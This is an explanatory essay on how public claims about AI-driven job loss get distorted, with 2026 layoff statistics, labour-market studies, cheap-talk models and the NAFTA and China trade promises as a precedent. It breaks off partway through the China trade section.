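# How politicians, firms and advocates misdescribe AI disruption, and what an honest account would require

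## What counts as misdescribing AI disruption?

AI disruption is harm or upheaval caused by artificial intelligence. It includes economic effects, such as lost jobs, lower pay and fewer openings for people starting out, and safety problems, such as misuse of AI systems, accidents and the possibility that people lose control of them. Employers, AI companies, investors, parties, unions and campaign groups all make public claims about how much of this is happening and why, and most of them benefit when the public believes one version over another. A misdescription is a public claim that departs from the evidence its speaker could have had. Speakers can misdescribe disruption by lying, selecting evidence, exaggerating or feigning certainty, and they can make it seem either more or less serious than the evidence suggests.

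### Exposure, displacement and job loss

Many disagreements about AI and work arise because speakers have different quantities in mind. Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 claims handlers, and researchers judge that AI could help with or perform 60 per cent of the tasks in the job. That share is the job's exposure. Exposure alone doesn't determine how many jobs will be lost, because the insurer might use the software to settle claims faster with the same staff.

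Suppose, though, that the insurer has the software read the forms and dismisses 200 handlers. Displacement is the loss of work because a machine now does the tasks, and here it is 200 jobs. That is also the gross job loss, the number of jobs that ended for this reason. If the software also leads the insurer or other firms to create 150 jobs, the net loss is 50.

All of these numbers are accurate, but any of them can mislead. "AI threatens 600 of 1,000 jobs" presents exposure as a forecast. A minister who mentions only the net 50 leaves out that the 150 new jobs may be in another city and may have gone to other people. The layoff count excludes the trainees the insurer would have hired next year and now will not. Attributing the layoffs to AI can also mislead. If the insurer lost its largest client that spring, some of the 200 might have lost their jobs anyway, and no headcount can show how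 many.

### Lies, errors and indifference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false, made to another person with the intention that the other person believe it. Someone who announces in good faith that the enemy has weapons, when it has none, is therefore mistaken but not lying. In a Jean-Paul Sartre story the entry cites, a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery where he is sure they will not find his comrade, and the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although what he told them was true. Philosophers disagree about the definition, and some count any deliberately deceptive message as a lie.

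Selective emphasis is a broad category between lying and honest error. Philosophers call it "paltering" when a speaker makes a true statement in order to mislead. For example, a reporter might ask a minister whether AI has eliminated any jobs at the tax office, and the minister might reply that the office hired 300 people this year. The reply may be true, but it invites the listener to conclude that no jobs were lost, and the minister may know otherwise.

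Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005) describes another kind of misdescription. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter picks statements to suit a purpose and hides that he does not care whether they are true. His statements may turn out to be true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who talks about the nation's divinely guided founders so that the crowd will see him as a patriot, not to plant false beliefs about history. Frankfurt thought bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", because it weakens the habit of paying attention to how things are. He also thought it unavoidable whenever people have to talk about things they do not know. A chief executive is in that position when an analyst presses for the size of the workforce in 2031, and so is a senator on a panel about superintelligence.

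These distinctions all depend on what a speaker was thinking, which outsiders can rarely know. A more workable test compares the claim with what the speaker could have known at the time. Applying it means recording the claim, its date and what an ordinary listener would take it to suggest, then gathering the evidence the speaker could have obtained by then. Some speakers can obtain more than others. A company knows why it cut its own staff, so its account of those layoffs has to meet a higher standard than a columnist's guess. An honest error passes if the speaker had checked the available evidence, and fails if a little reading would have corrected it. The result applies only to the claim and leaves open whether the speaker was lying or careless.

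Neither later events nor a speaker's motive settles whether a claim misdescribed AI disruption. A forecast that proved wrong may have been a fair reading of the evidence at the time, and one that came true may have been a guess presented as knowledge. A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not prove the claim false. A union has reason to emphasize job losses from AI, but the losses may still be real, and an AI company has reason to call its product safe, but the product may be safe.

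The test's weak point is the phrase "could have known", which is vague. When there is little evidence, a wide range of claims about the scale of disruption will be consistent with it, so often a speaker can be faulted only for sounding too confident.

### The forms of distortion

Claims about AI disruption can go wrong in at least seven ways. The lines in the table are inventions.

| Form | An invented line | What is wrong |
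|---|---|---|
| Denial | "Nobody in this country has lost a job to AI." | The speaker could have found people who had. |
| Inflation | "AI will wipe out half of all office jobs by next Christmas." | It treats exposure as a forecast, and adds a date from nowhere. |
| Wrong cause | "AI forced us to let 900 people go," from a firm whose sales fell by a third. | The firm knew of a larger cause and left it out. |
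| False certainty | "Our model is completely safe." | No testing the company did could support "completely". |
| False inevitability | "Nobody can slow this down, so there is no point arguing about it." | It presents a choice that people are making as a fact of nature. |
| False choice | "Either we leave the AI companies alone or we lose to China." | Other policies exist, and the speaker has heard of them. |
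| Misfit remedy | "We will protect call-centre staff from chatbots by cutting immigration." | The measure would not touch the cause of the harm. |

An employer that blames AI for layoffs caused mostly by weak sales is AI washing. A politician who responds to job losses from chatbots by proposing border controls is misattributing blame, which means holding one cause, often foreigners, responsible for harm done mostly by another. Such claims can get the scale of the losses right and still lead to help going to the wrong place.

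False inevitability, false choice and the misfit remedy are claims about what can be done, so refuting them takes different evidence. Naming a third policy that was available is enough to refute a false choice. A remedy is a misfit if it would not reach the people who bear the harm. Inevitability is harder to judge because a modest version is often right. One small country probably cannot stop the development of AI, but it can still decide how its own hospitals use it. A single sentence can also contain several kinds of misdescription. "AI will take every driving job within three years and nothing can be done" combines inflation, false certainty and false inevitability.

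### Why incentives shape words

Political scientists have studied the pressures behind such claims. David Mayhew's *Congress* (2004, first published in 1974) argues that re-election is the main motive of American legislators and shapes both their behaviour and their policies. One way they pursue it is credit claiming, which Mayhew defines as acting so as to create a belief that one is personally responsible for getting the government to do something desirable. This works best for small, local goods. Voters may well believe a member who takes credit for a dam, even if he had nothing to do with it. Hardly anyone will believe a member who says he personally curbed inflation, because voters know that there are hundreds of legislators and cannot easily check who did what.

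On large matters, legislators fall back on what Mayhew calls position taking, which means making public judgements that please their audience. "The position itself is the political commodity," he writes, and the speaker does not have to make anything happen. He describes offices that keep two form letters on a controversial issue, one for constituents in favour and one for those against, worded so that they do not directly contradict each other. AI's effect on the national labour market is one of these large matters. A member of Congress can plausibly claim credit for a retraining grant in the district but not for rescuing the country's clerical workers, and so has a strong incentive to talk about those workers but little incentive to be exact.

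It is less clear whether any of this wins votes. Mayhew thought the effects very hard to measure. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper that draws on large surveys of constituents, found no gain in approval from credit claiming, with estimates precise enough to rule out even small gains. The paper's explanation is that voters do not hear the claims, since probably only 1 to 5 per cent of constituents subscribe to their legislator's newsletter or follow the legislator on social media. This weakens the case that credit claiming wins votes, but not the case that incentives shape what politicians say, because politicians act on what they believe wins votes. Mayhew remarked that it would be hard to find a congressman who thought he could wait for precise information.

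In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. The strategies he listed include keeping a subject off the agenda, scapegoating, passing the buck and jumping on the bandwagon. Several of the distortions in the table would serve these strategies. Denying job losses keeps them off the agenda, naming the wrong cause supplies a scapegoat, and calling the losses inevitable passes the buck to the technology.

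*Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because respondents thought them better leaders. But every respondent in an experiment is shown the statement, and a 2025 working paper suggests that real statements reach few voters. Voters who see only the headline may blame a governor who accepts responsibility and give no credit for the candour.

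Politicians have more reason to misdescribe AI disruption when its losses fall heavily on a few people and its gains are spread thinly over many. Suppose that each of the insurer's 200 dismissed handlers loses $40,000 in the first year, $8 million in total, while two million customers each save $5 on their premiums, $10 million in total. By that count the change is worth making. But the 200 families know exactly what happened to them, and few customers notice a $5 saving. A politician who sides with the handlers has an attentive audience and no reason to mention the $10 million. One who defends the change has almost no audience, and will find it easier to deny the losses than to argue that the gains outweigh them.

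### What a biased adviser can still tell us

If most speakers have a stake, one response is to ignore them all. Economic theory suggests that this throws away too much. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows more than the listener and wants something different from the listener's action. Their central result is that the adviser's messages sort the truth into bands and reveal only which band it falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a sound one; the theorem stands.)

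The standard textbook case applies easily to AI. Suppose a disruption's severity is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The adviser knows the severity, but the listener, say a legislature, does not. The legislature wants a response that matches the severity, so that a severity of 0.4 gets a response of 0.4. The adviser wants the response to be higher by an amount *b*, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants. The adviser's message does not directly affect either side's loss, and the legislature knows the size of the bias.

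Suppose an adviser wants the legislature to respond as if every figure were higher than it is by *b* = 0.1. Honest reporting cannot last, because if the legislature took every figure at face value, she would report 0.5 when she saw 0.4. Knowing this, the legislature would subtract 0.1, so she would add 0.2, and so on without end.

A coarser message survives. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with the line between them at some cut-off *c*. On hearing "low" the legislature responds with the middle of the lower band, *c*/2, and on hearing "high" with the middle of the upper one, (1 + *c*)/2. The words stay credible only if an adviser who sees exactly *c* does not mind which she uses, and that requires her preferred response, *c* + *b*, to lie halfway between the two:

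*c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the responses are 0.15 and 0.65. An adviser who sees 0.2 wants a response of 0.3, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she honestly says "low". An adviser who sees 0.35 wants 0.45, which is nearer to 0.65, so she says "high".

A third word, "medium", would not help. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture notes on company disclosure, shows that each band has to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.4 here. Three bands would therefore need more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 on a scale of length 1. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the upper of two bands would have to be wider than the lower by the whole length of the scale, so the legislature learns nothing even from "low" and "high".

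The more biased an adviser is, the less precise the information a listener can get from her. With no advice, the legislature's average squared error is about 0.083. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 reduces it to about 0.031, and an unbiased adviser would reduce it to zero. The average response is 0.5 whether the biased adviser speaks or not, because the legislature allows for her bias, so she gains nothing from it. On average, she too would do better if the legislature could trust her more.

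The listener also learns more from "low," which narrows the truth to a range of 0.3, than from "high," which leaves a range of 0.7. The difference arises because the adviser always wants a bigger response. *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky's 2024 lecture notes from MIT, gives the intuition that a speaker who is biased upward can credibly "confess" to the lowest state. Jiang cites a 2003 analysis by Morgan and Stocken that found the same asymmetry in stock recommendations, where investors unsure whether an analyst shares their interests can trust the bad news but not the good. By the same reasoning, a union's concession that a closure had nothing to do with AI deserves more weight than its claim that another one did, and a software vendor's admission that its product replaced few workers deserves more weight than a claim that it replaced thousands.

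The rule depends on knowing which way the speaker leans. A company that warns that its own AI is dangerous seems to be admitting a fault, but the warning may also advertise how powerful the product is. In the model, the listener knows both the direction and the size of the bias. The public often knows neither, and a listener who underestimates the bias can be fooled in ways that the legislature in the example cannot.

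The simple model also leaves out that a speaker in a real debate may be slanted on one question and nearly neutral on another. Wolitzky's example is a seller with two goods who wants only to make a sale. He can credibly reveal which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. A campaigner who always wants more alarm about jobs might likewise be reliable on whether translators or accountants are worse hit, provided she has no preference between them. Wolitzky cautions that it is unclear whether results like this hold once the speaker has even a slight preference of her own.

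Managers risk more by lying in some statements than in others. Jiang contrasts the 8-K, a report that listed American companies must file on major events, with managers' earnings forecasts. Facts in an 8-K can be partly checked, so a model can reasonably assume that managers either tell the truth or keep quiet. A legal "safe harbour" makes it much less risky to slant a forecast, and most of what executives say about AI and future employment consists of forecasts.

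## How much job loss has AI caused, and how can anyone tell?

Past layoffs are easier to check than an executive's forecast because they leave records, which show how many jobs ended but seldom why. To measure AI's effect, a researcher would need to know how many people have work today and how many would have had it if the AI systems of the past four years had never appeared. Nobody can observe the second number, which economists call the counterfactual, so no headcount could show how many of the insurer's 200 dismissed claims handlers would have lost their jobs anyway.

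Anyone who estimates AI job losses has to fill that gap somehow. People who tally layoff announcements take the employer's word, and survey researchers ask executives to estimate. Others compare the present with earlier decades, or compare workers in exposed jobs with workers in jobs AI can barely affect. These methods go wrong in different ways, so two figures that seem to contradict each other may both be accurate.

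### The reasons employers announce

The most quoted American figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, about 21 per cent of all announced cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). They cited it for 54,694 in the same months of 2025. About two thirds of the 214,218 cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023 were announced in 2026.

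AI's share of announced job cuts has grown faster than the number of AI-cited cuts because total cuts fell, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The total dropped by 41 per cent, from 1,170,821 in the first eleven months of 2025 to 692,510 in the same months of 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The 2025 total was unusually large and included 293,753 cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) attributed to DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. AI's share of the 2025 total was 4.7 per cent, or 6.2 per cent without the DOGE cuts. A speaker who says that AI's share of layoffs has more than quadrupled is correct, but the number of AI-cited cuts rose about 2.6 times.

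Employers cited AI for 1,265 job cuts in October 2026 and 20,992 in November, or 3 per cent and 28 per cent of each month's total. The increase came from a few large employers announcing plans, not from a sudden improvement in AI. One was Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, which plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Consumer products firms announced 16,807 cuts in November, and employers in Ohio, the company's home state, announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan for the next four years probably accounts for much of both the consumer products and Ohio totals.

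Procter & Gamble named AI as one reason among several, and the insurer Allstate called it a factor. Challenger seems to record each cut under a single reason, since Human Resources Director adds the cuts blamed on AI to those blamed on market and economic conditions and gets 46,099, or 61 per cent of November's announcements. When a company gives three reasons for one round of cuts, such a tally has to put all the jobs under one of them. Some announced cuts also never happen, because the firm changes its mind or enough people leave on their own.

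### The same cuts set against all layoffs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures layoffs, whether or not anyone announces them, through its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which samples about 21,000 workplaces. The bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) defines layoffs and discharges as separations that the employer initiates. The category includes firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs as well as downsizing and closures.

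A fair comparison of the official and Challenger counts uses the same months for both. Officially, there were 1.66 million layoffs and discharges in January 2026, according to YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), and a peak of 1.867 million in March, according to Khaleej Times' *US job openings drop in March; hires increase sharply* (2026). The count fell to 1.641 million by September, the latest month in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* (2026), and was 1.567 million in October, according to Carter's *Job Market* (2026). The total for January to October, including the months not listed here, is about 17.1 million. Subtracting November from the Challenger figures gives the matching counts of announced cuts.

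| January to October 2026 | Number | Share of all layoffs and discharges |
|---|---|---|
| All layoffs and discharges (JOLTS) | about 17,130,000 | 100% |
| All announced cuts (Challenger) | 617,189 | 3.6% |
| Announced cuts for which employers cited AI | 121,401 | 0.7% |

AI accounts for about a fifth of announced job cuts but less than a hundredth of all layoffs. Both shares count the same AI cuts, and they differ because there is only about one announced cut for every 28 layoffs. If AI had caused a fifth of all layoffs, it would have caused about 3.4 million in ten months, and nobody has evidence for that.

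The same calculation for 2025, using the 21.169 million layoffs and discharges in FRED's *Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), gives 0.26 per cent. The share of all layoffs for which AI was cited has nearly tripled in a year, while average monthly layoffs fell from 1.76 million to 1.71 million.

The official total of 17.1 million includes people sacked for theft and fairground staff let go in September, so the 0.7 per cent figure may understate AI's part. If half of the total were cases like these, AI-cited cuts would be 1.4 per cent of the rest.

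JOLTS is also too imprecise to detect changes as small as the job cuts that employers attribute to AI. Between April and May 2026, total layoffs had to change by 237,000 for the difference to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026). All the cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023 would fall short of that threshold even if they had happened in a single month.

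Figures for single industries are even less reliable. On 1 September the Bureau reported that layoffs in finance and insurance had dropped by 22,000 in July, to 14,000, and highlighted the drop in its monthly summary. After more employers replied, it revised the July figure to 32,000, which erased nearly all of the drop. Milwaukee Sun's *US job openings jump as layoffs fall in September* notes that the share of workplaces answering the survey is also well below its pre-pandemic level. JOLTS can show that no enormous wave of layoffs has arrived, but not whether AI ended 50,000 jobs in 2026 or 250,000.

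### Why the small share is neither a floor nor a ceiling

The 0.7 per cent would be a minimum if AI had caused every cut that employers attribute to it. But employers have their own reasons for naming AI, and some of those cuts would have happened without it. Others are made in advance, when a board dismisses staff because it believes software will do their work in two years. AI is then the reason for the decision, but it is not yet doing the work, and the firm may have to hire again if the software does not work as well as expected.

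It is not a maximum either, because small firms rarely announce layoffs, and a large firm that replaces a team with software can call the change a restructuring. The notices that larger employers must give before mass layoffs would help only if firms had to state truthfully what part AI played. Some jobs are lost at a different firm from the one that adopted AI. If a bank replaces an outside call centre with a chatbot, the call centre lays off staff and can truthfully say that it lost a client. JOLTS leaves out the self-employed, and neither count includes freelancers who lose their living, such as a translator whose commissions dry up.

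The largest omission is probably hiring that never happens. About 3.1 million Americans quit their jobs in July 2026, nearly twice as many as employers laid off, so a firm can shrink quickly by not replacing people who quit. The insurer could go from 1,000 handlers to 800 without dismissing anyone.

Hiring in finance and insurance shows how hard it is to tell whether AI is causing job loss. By the Bureau's first estimate, firms there hired 92,000 people in July 2026, down from 151,000 a year earlier, while their layoffs hardly changed. That pattern could mean that firms were using AI to absorb the work of people who leave, or that they were worried about the economy. Economists cited by Milwaukee Sun thought the US-Israeli war with Iran was making employers hesitate to hire. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings then rose in October, by 162,000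 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Many jobs in these industries look especially vulnerable to AI. An opening is only an intention to hire, but a firm that expected software to do the work would have little reason to advertise the job.

AI's true share of layoffs could be higher than the share employers attribute to it, even if they exaggerate, because nobody records the layoffs AI causes without being cited. Suppose that half of the 121,401 AI-cited cuts had other causes, which leaves about 61,000, and that AI was the unannounced cause of one in fifty of the other 17 million layoffs, which adds about 340,000. The true share would then be 2.3 per cent, more than three times the cited one. Both assumptions are invented, but no existing source could rule them out.

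### What firms and workers report

Surveys reach firms that make no announcements. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a rotating sample of more than a million businesses about AI. Kathryn Bonney and colleagues analysed the early answers in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024) and found that 5.4 per cent of firms were using AI. Many of those firms used it for tasks that workers had done before, but few had reduced their headcount because of it. The share of firms counted as using AI depends on how the question is worded. It rose by more than half in late 2025, when the Bureau switched from asking only about AI used to produce goods and services to asking about AI used in any business function.

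*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, draws on surveys of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The American data came from a regular survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. About 70 per cent of the executives' firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7 per cent over the next three years. Applied to American payrolls of roughly 160 million, that rate would mean a loss of about 1.1 million jobs, far more than employers have so far announced.

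Executives know things about their own firms that outsiders don't, but they still have to guess at AI's effect on headcount. A finance director can look up how many people work for the company, but not how many would have worked there without AI. Surveys like this also miss effects on firms that don't use AI but lose business to rivals that do. Their results go out of date quickly, since AI systems improved a great deal during 2026.

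The employees whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 per cent over three years. Neither group has a record of forecasting such changes well, and the employees had less information.

Workers are better placed to say how AI has changed their own work. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time. The records showed no change in earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. Saved time may not affect pay or hours, because workers may spend it on other tasks or on checking the software's output. The study covers only the first two years of chatbots, in a country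 whose labour institutions differ from those elsewhere. Like any survey of people in work, it provides little information about applicants who were not hired, and they rarely learn whether AI contributed to their rejection.

### The mix of occupations

If AI were remaking the labour market, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). They used a dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment. If an economy goes from 60 office workers and 40 carers to 55 and 45, each share has moved by 5 points, so the index is 5. This means 5 workers in every 100 would have to switch back to restore the old mix.

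The Yale researchers found no discernible disruption of the labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared how fast the mix of occupations changed in that period with how fast it changed as office computers spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. The mix was changing only about one percentage point faster than in the internet years, and part of the shift had begun before ChatGPT came out.

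That is good evidence against claims that AI had already transformed work by 2025, but much weaker evidence against smaller losses. An occupation that employs 1 per cent of workers could lose a fifth of its jobs and move the index by only about 0.2 points. The index also misses shifts within an occupation from trainees to experienced staff. And the comparison assumes that AI will change work at a similar pace to earlier technologies. Offices took years to buy computers and reorganise around them, so on past experience there would be little change in the first three years whether the eventual effect is large or small.

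### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign of harm so far comes from payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, used anonymous monthly data on millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) they sorted occupations by exposure to AI and tracked employment by age. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 6 per cent in the most exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by nearly 20 per cent from its peak.

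A downturn at software companies could produce those numbers even if AI had no effect. The study therefore compared workers inside the same firm in the same month, so that anything affecting all of a firm's staff equally would cancel out. Employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs still showed a relative decline of 13 per cent.

The 13 per cent figure is easy to misquote as the share of young workers who lost their jobs. A firm might start with 100 young workers in highly exposed jobs and 100 in jobs that AI barely touches, and three years later have 96 and 110. The exposed group would then be 13 per cent smaller than if it had grown like the other, but only four jobs would have disappeared. Most of the gap could consist of people the firm never hired, who don't appear in layoff counts.

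Critics of the paper have focused on other explanations. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose in 2022, around the time chatbots appeared. Comparing workers within a firm removes the effect of a shock that hits everyone there, but not of one that falls mainly on junior programmers, and a firm that has hired too many people usually stops recruiting beginners first. The Stanford researchers reply that the pattern remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They also found the declines where people use AI to automate tasks but not where they use it to assist with them, a difference that higher interest rates would not obviously produce.

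Comparing employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI can also overstate the number of young people out of work. If graduates who would have become programmers take jobs in shops instead, they add to employment in the less exposed group and widen the gap between the groups, even though they have work. The gap still reflects the fact that they could not get the jobs they had trained for.

Using government household surveys, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found in *AI and Jobs* (2025) that unemployment had risen no faster among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed. Their data cover workers of all ages, so both this finding and the Stanford result could be true if the harm fell on a small group at the start of their careers. The surveys include too few young programmers to test this.

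### What the figures support

There is strong evidence that AI had not caused a wave of layoffs across the American economy by the autumn of 2026. In October employers laid off 1 per cent of their workers, a rate Irwin describes as near historic lows, and unemployment was 4.1 per cent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Goldman Sachs also concluded in November that no such wave had yet come.

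Official productivity figures are loosely consistent with that reading. Output per hour outside farming grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its range over the past two years. If firms had handed 1 per cent of all working hours to machines in that year without losing output, that alone would have raised productivity by about one percentage point. Growth of 2.1 per cent makes mass displacement unlikely, but AI could still have eliminated several hundred thousand jobs, because that would have raised productivity by only a fraction of a point.

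AI has cost some American jobs. Employers have named it in more than 200,000 cuts since 2023, and it would be strange if all of them were wrong or lying. But the claim that AI causes a fifth of layoffs is wrong, because it applies a share of announced cuts to all layoffs, a total nearly thirty times larger. The figures are consistent with anything from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand lost jobs, so anyone who gives one exact number is claiming more certainty than the evidence supports.

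The evidence that AI has harmed young workers is moderate. The payroll records are large and detailed and the within-firm comparison is good, but other explanations could still plausibly account for part of the decline. An honest speaker could say that AI has probably made it harder to get a first job in programming or customer service, but that nobody knows how many fewer of these jobs exist because of it.

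Evidence about single occupations and industries is best for young software developers. For office work more broadly, researchers often have to rely on figures for whole industries, which mix programmers with receptionists. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the layoff rate in the information sector, which includes many technology jobs, rose from 1.3 to 2.4 per cent in the year to March 2026, the largest rise of any sector. By September it had fallen to 1.7 per cent. The Bureau counts a monthly change in that sector as significant only if it is at least about 0.7 points. By that rough measure the March rise was real, but the 0.4-point difference between September 2025 and September 2026 could be noise. Someone could therefore quote only the March figure to claim that technology jobs had collapsed, or only the September figure to claim that nothing had happened.

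## What happened to the promises made to workers about trade?

Picking the convenient figure was just as common in an older American argument about foreign trade and lost jobs. Enough time has passed for researchers to compare what politicians told workers with what happened to them. Most of the promises concerned two decisions. In 1993 Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which phased out tariffs between the United States, Mexico and Canada, and in 2000 it gave China permanent access to the American market at ordinary tariff rates.

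### The NAFTA numbers

In his *Remarks at the Signing Ceremony for the Supplemental Agreements* (1993), President Bill Clinton said NAFTA would create 200,000 American jobs in its first two years and a million in its first five. A few hours later, his press secretary blamed the million on a staff error and gave new figures of 200,000 new export-related jobs in two years and 900,000 jobs that would depend on exports to Mexico by 1995. At a White House *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1993) that afternoon, the official said about 700,000 jobs already depended on those exports. Clinton's speech had counted jobs that exports would support as new jobs.

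According to Faux, in *The Failed Case for NAFTA*, a briefing for the union-backed Economic Policy Institute, the administration got the 200,000 figure by rounding up a forecast by Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, two economists who favoured the agreement. Hufbauer, in *North American Free Trade Agreement*, put the gain at about 171,000 net new jobs by 1995, compared with 1990. Most of that period came before NAFTA took effect in January 1994. Faux adds that the estimate included the effect of reforms Mexico had already made, and that on the forecasters' own figures NAFTA itself would create only 23,000 more jobs.

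Opponents had worse numbers. Ross Perot, the Texas businessman who ran for president in 1992, warned in a debate that employers would move factories to Mexico for dollar-an-hour labour with "a giant sucking sound going south" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1992). He later relied on a study that put 5.9 million American jobs at risk. By the White House official's account, the study counted every job in industries where direct labour made up more than 20 per cent of costs as at risk of moving. The official was trying to discredit the figure, but if the description is right, Perot was treating a measure of exposure as a forecast of job losses. Moving that many jobs would have required Mexico to raise its exports to the United States by $350 billion, roughly its entire national output.

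Both sides could have used a better source, published three months before Clinton's speech. In *Estimating the Effects of NAFTA*, Arnold (1993) reviewed 19 studies for the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress. He concluded that the winners from the agreement would gain more than the losers lost, and that the effects on the United States would be small for many years because Mexico's economy was about 4 per cent as large. Most estimates of the gain ranged from nothing to 0.3 per cent of national output. He warned against relying on any single model.

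Arnold also compared the gain in output with the number of jobs that would have to move from shrinking industries to growing ones. Three studies had enough data, and they implied gains of $35,000, $92,000 and $342,000 a year for each job moved. He distrusted the largest figure. Even the smallest would have been enough to compensate displaced workers generously, but the official who briefed reporters said little about compensation. The official said that total losses would be no more than 200,000 jobs over 15 years and that gains would be much larger. When a reporter pointed out that the new jobs would not go to the same people, the official answered that there would be "some transitions in the economy".

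The job forecast also assumed that Mexico would keep buying more from the United States than it sold there. Citizens Trade Campaign's *Pro-Nafta Forecasts Have Failed Spectacularly* (2011), a sheet from a coalition of NAFTA's critics, quotes Hufbauer and Schott's assumption of a yearly American surplus of $7 billion to $9 billion by 1995. But the peso collapsed at the end of 1994, which made Mexican goods cheaper. The American trade balance with Mexico went from a surplus of $1.7 billion in 1993 to a deficit of $16.2 billion in 1996. Faux had warned in 1993 that the peso was overvalued and likely to fall after Mexico's 1994 election.

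The Economic Policy Institute calculated from that swing that trade with Mexico had eliminated 250,710 American jobs, or about 14,000 for every billion dollars of change in the balance. For Mexico and Canada together, its figure was 420,208. NAFTA's supporters had used the same kind of arithmetic when they expected a surplus. The method is weak in either direction because it assumes that every import replaces something an American would have made and that nobody who loses work to imports finds another job. American payrolls grew by more than 8 million between 1993 and 1996, mostly for reasons unrelated to Mexico.

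*Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2024) later compared counties that depended in 1990 on industries vulnerable to NAFTA with other counties. The vulnerable counties suffered large and lasting job losses after the agreement took effect, and their voters turned away from Clinton's Democratic Party. The comparison measures how far these counties fell behind others, so it cannot give a national total of jobs lost. Brookings' *NAFTA Setting the Record Straight* called the gross displacement of American jobs negligible. That may be true nationally, but a small national loss can still be severe in the counties where it is concentrated.

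Clinton could have known that his figure of 200,000 jobs was too firm, because Arnold's review was available and did not support such a firm number. Perot's 5.9 million was even less justified by what he could have known. Old claims also become less accurate as people repeat them. *NAFTA's Legacy*, a fact sheet from the campaign group Public Citizen, says Clinton promised 200,000 jobs a year for five years, which adds up to the million that his press office withdrew.

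### Opening trade with China

In a speech at Johns Hopkins University in March 2000, Clinton described the agreement with China as a one-way street. China would open its markets, and the United States would only maintain the access it already gave Chinese goods. He said American companies would be able "to export products without exporting jobs".

Clinton's statement about tariffs was accurate, but it encouraged listeners to think that little would change on the American side. The United States already charged China low rates, though Congress had to renew them every year. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the 2000 law made those rates permanent. That mattered to a company deciding whether to build a factory in China, because a single lost vote would have made its exports far more expensive. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott later found that American factory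 jobs fell most in the industries where the threatened tariff increase had been largest.

Opponents again forecast job losses, with the Economic Policy Institute predicting in 2000 that the deal would eliminate more than 800,000 jobs over about a decade. Critics dismissed this as alarmism, but later estimates were higher.

In the best-known research, *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work. They assigned each zone a share of the growth in Chinese imports according to the industries that employed its residents, so a zone full of furniture factories got a large share. Imports could also have grown because what Americans wanted to buy had changed, so the economists used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from China's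 increasing strength as an exporter.

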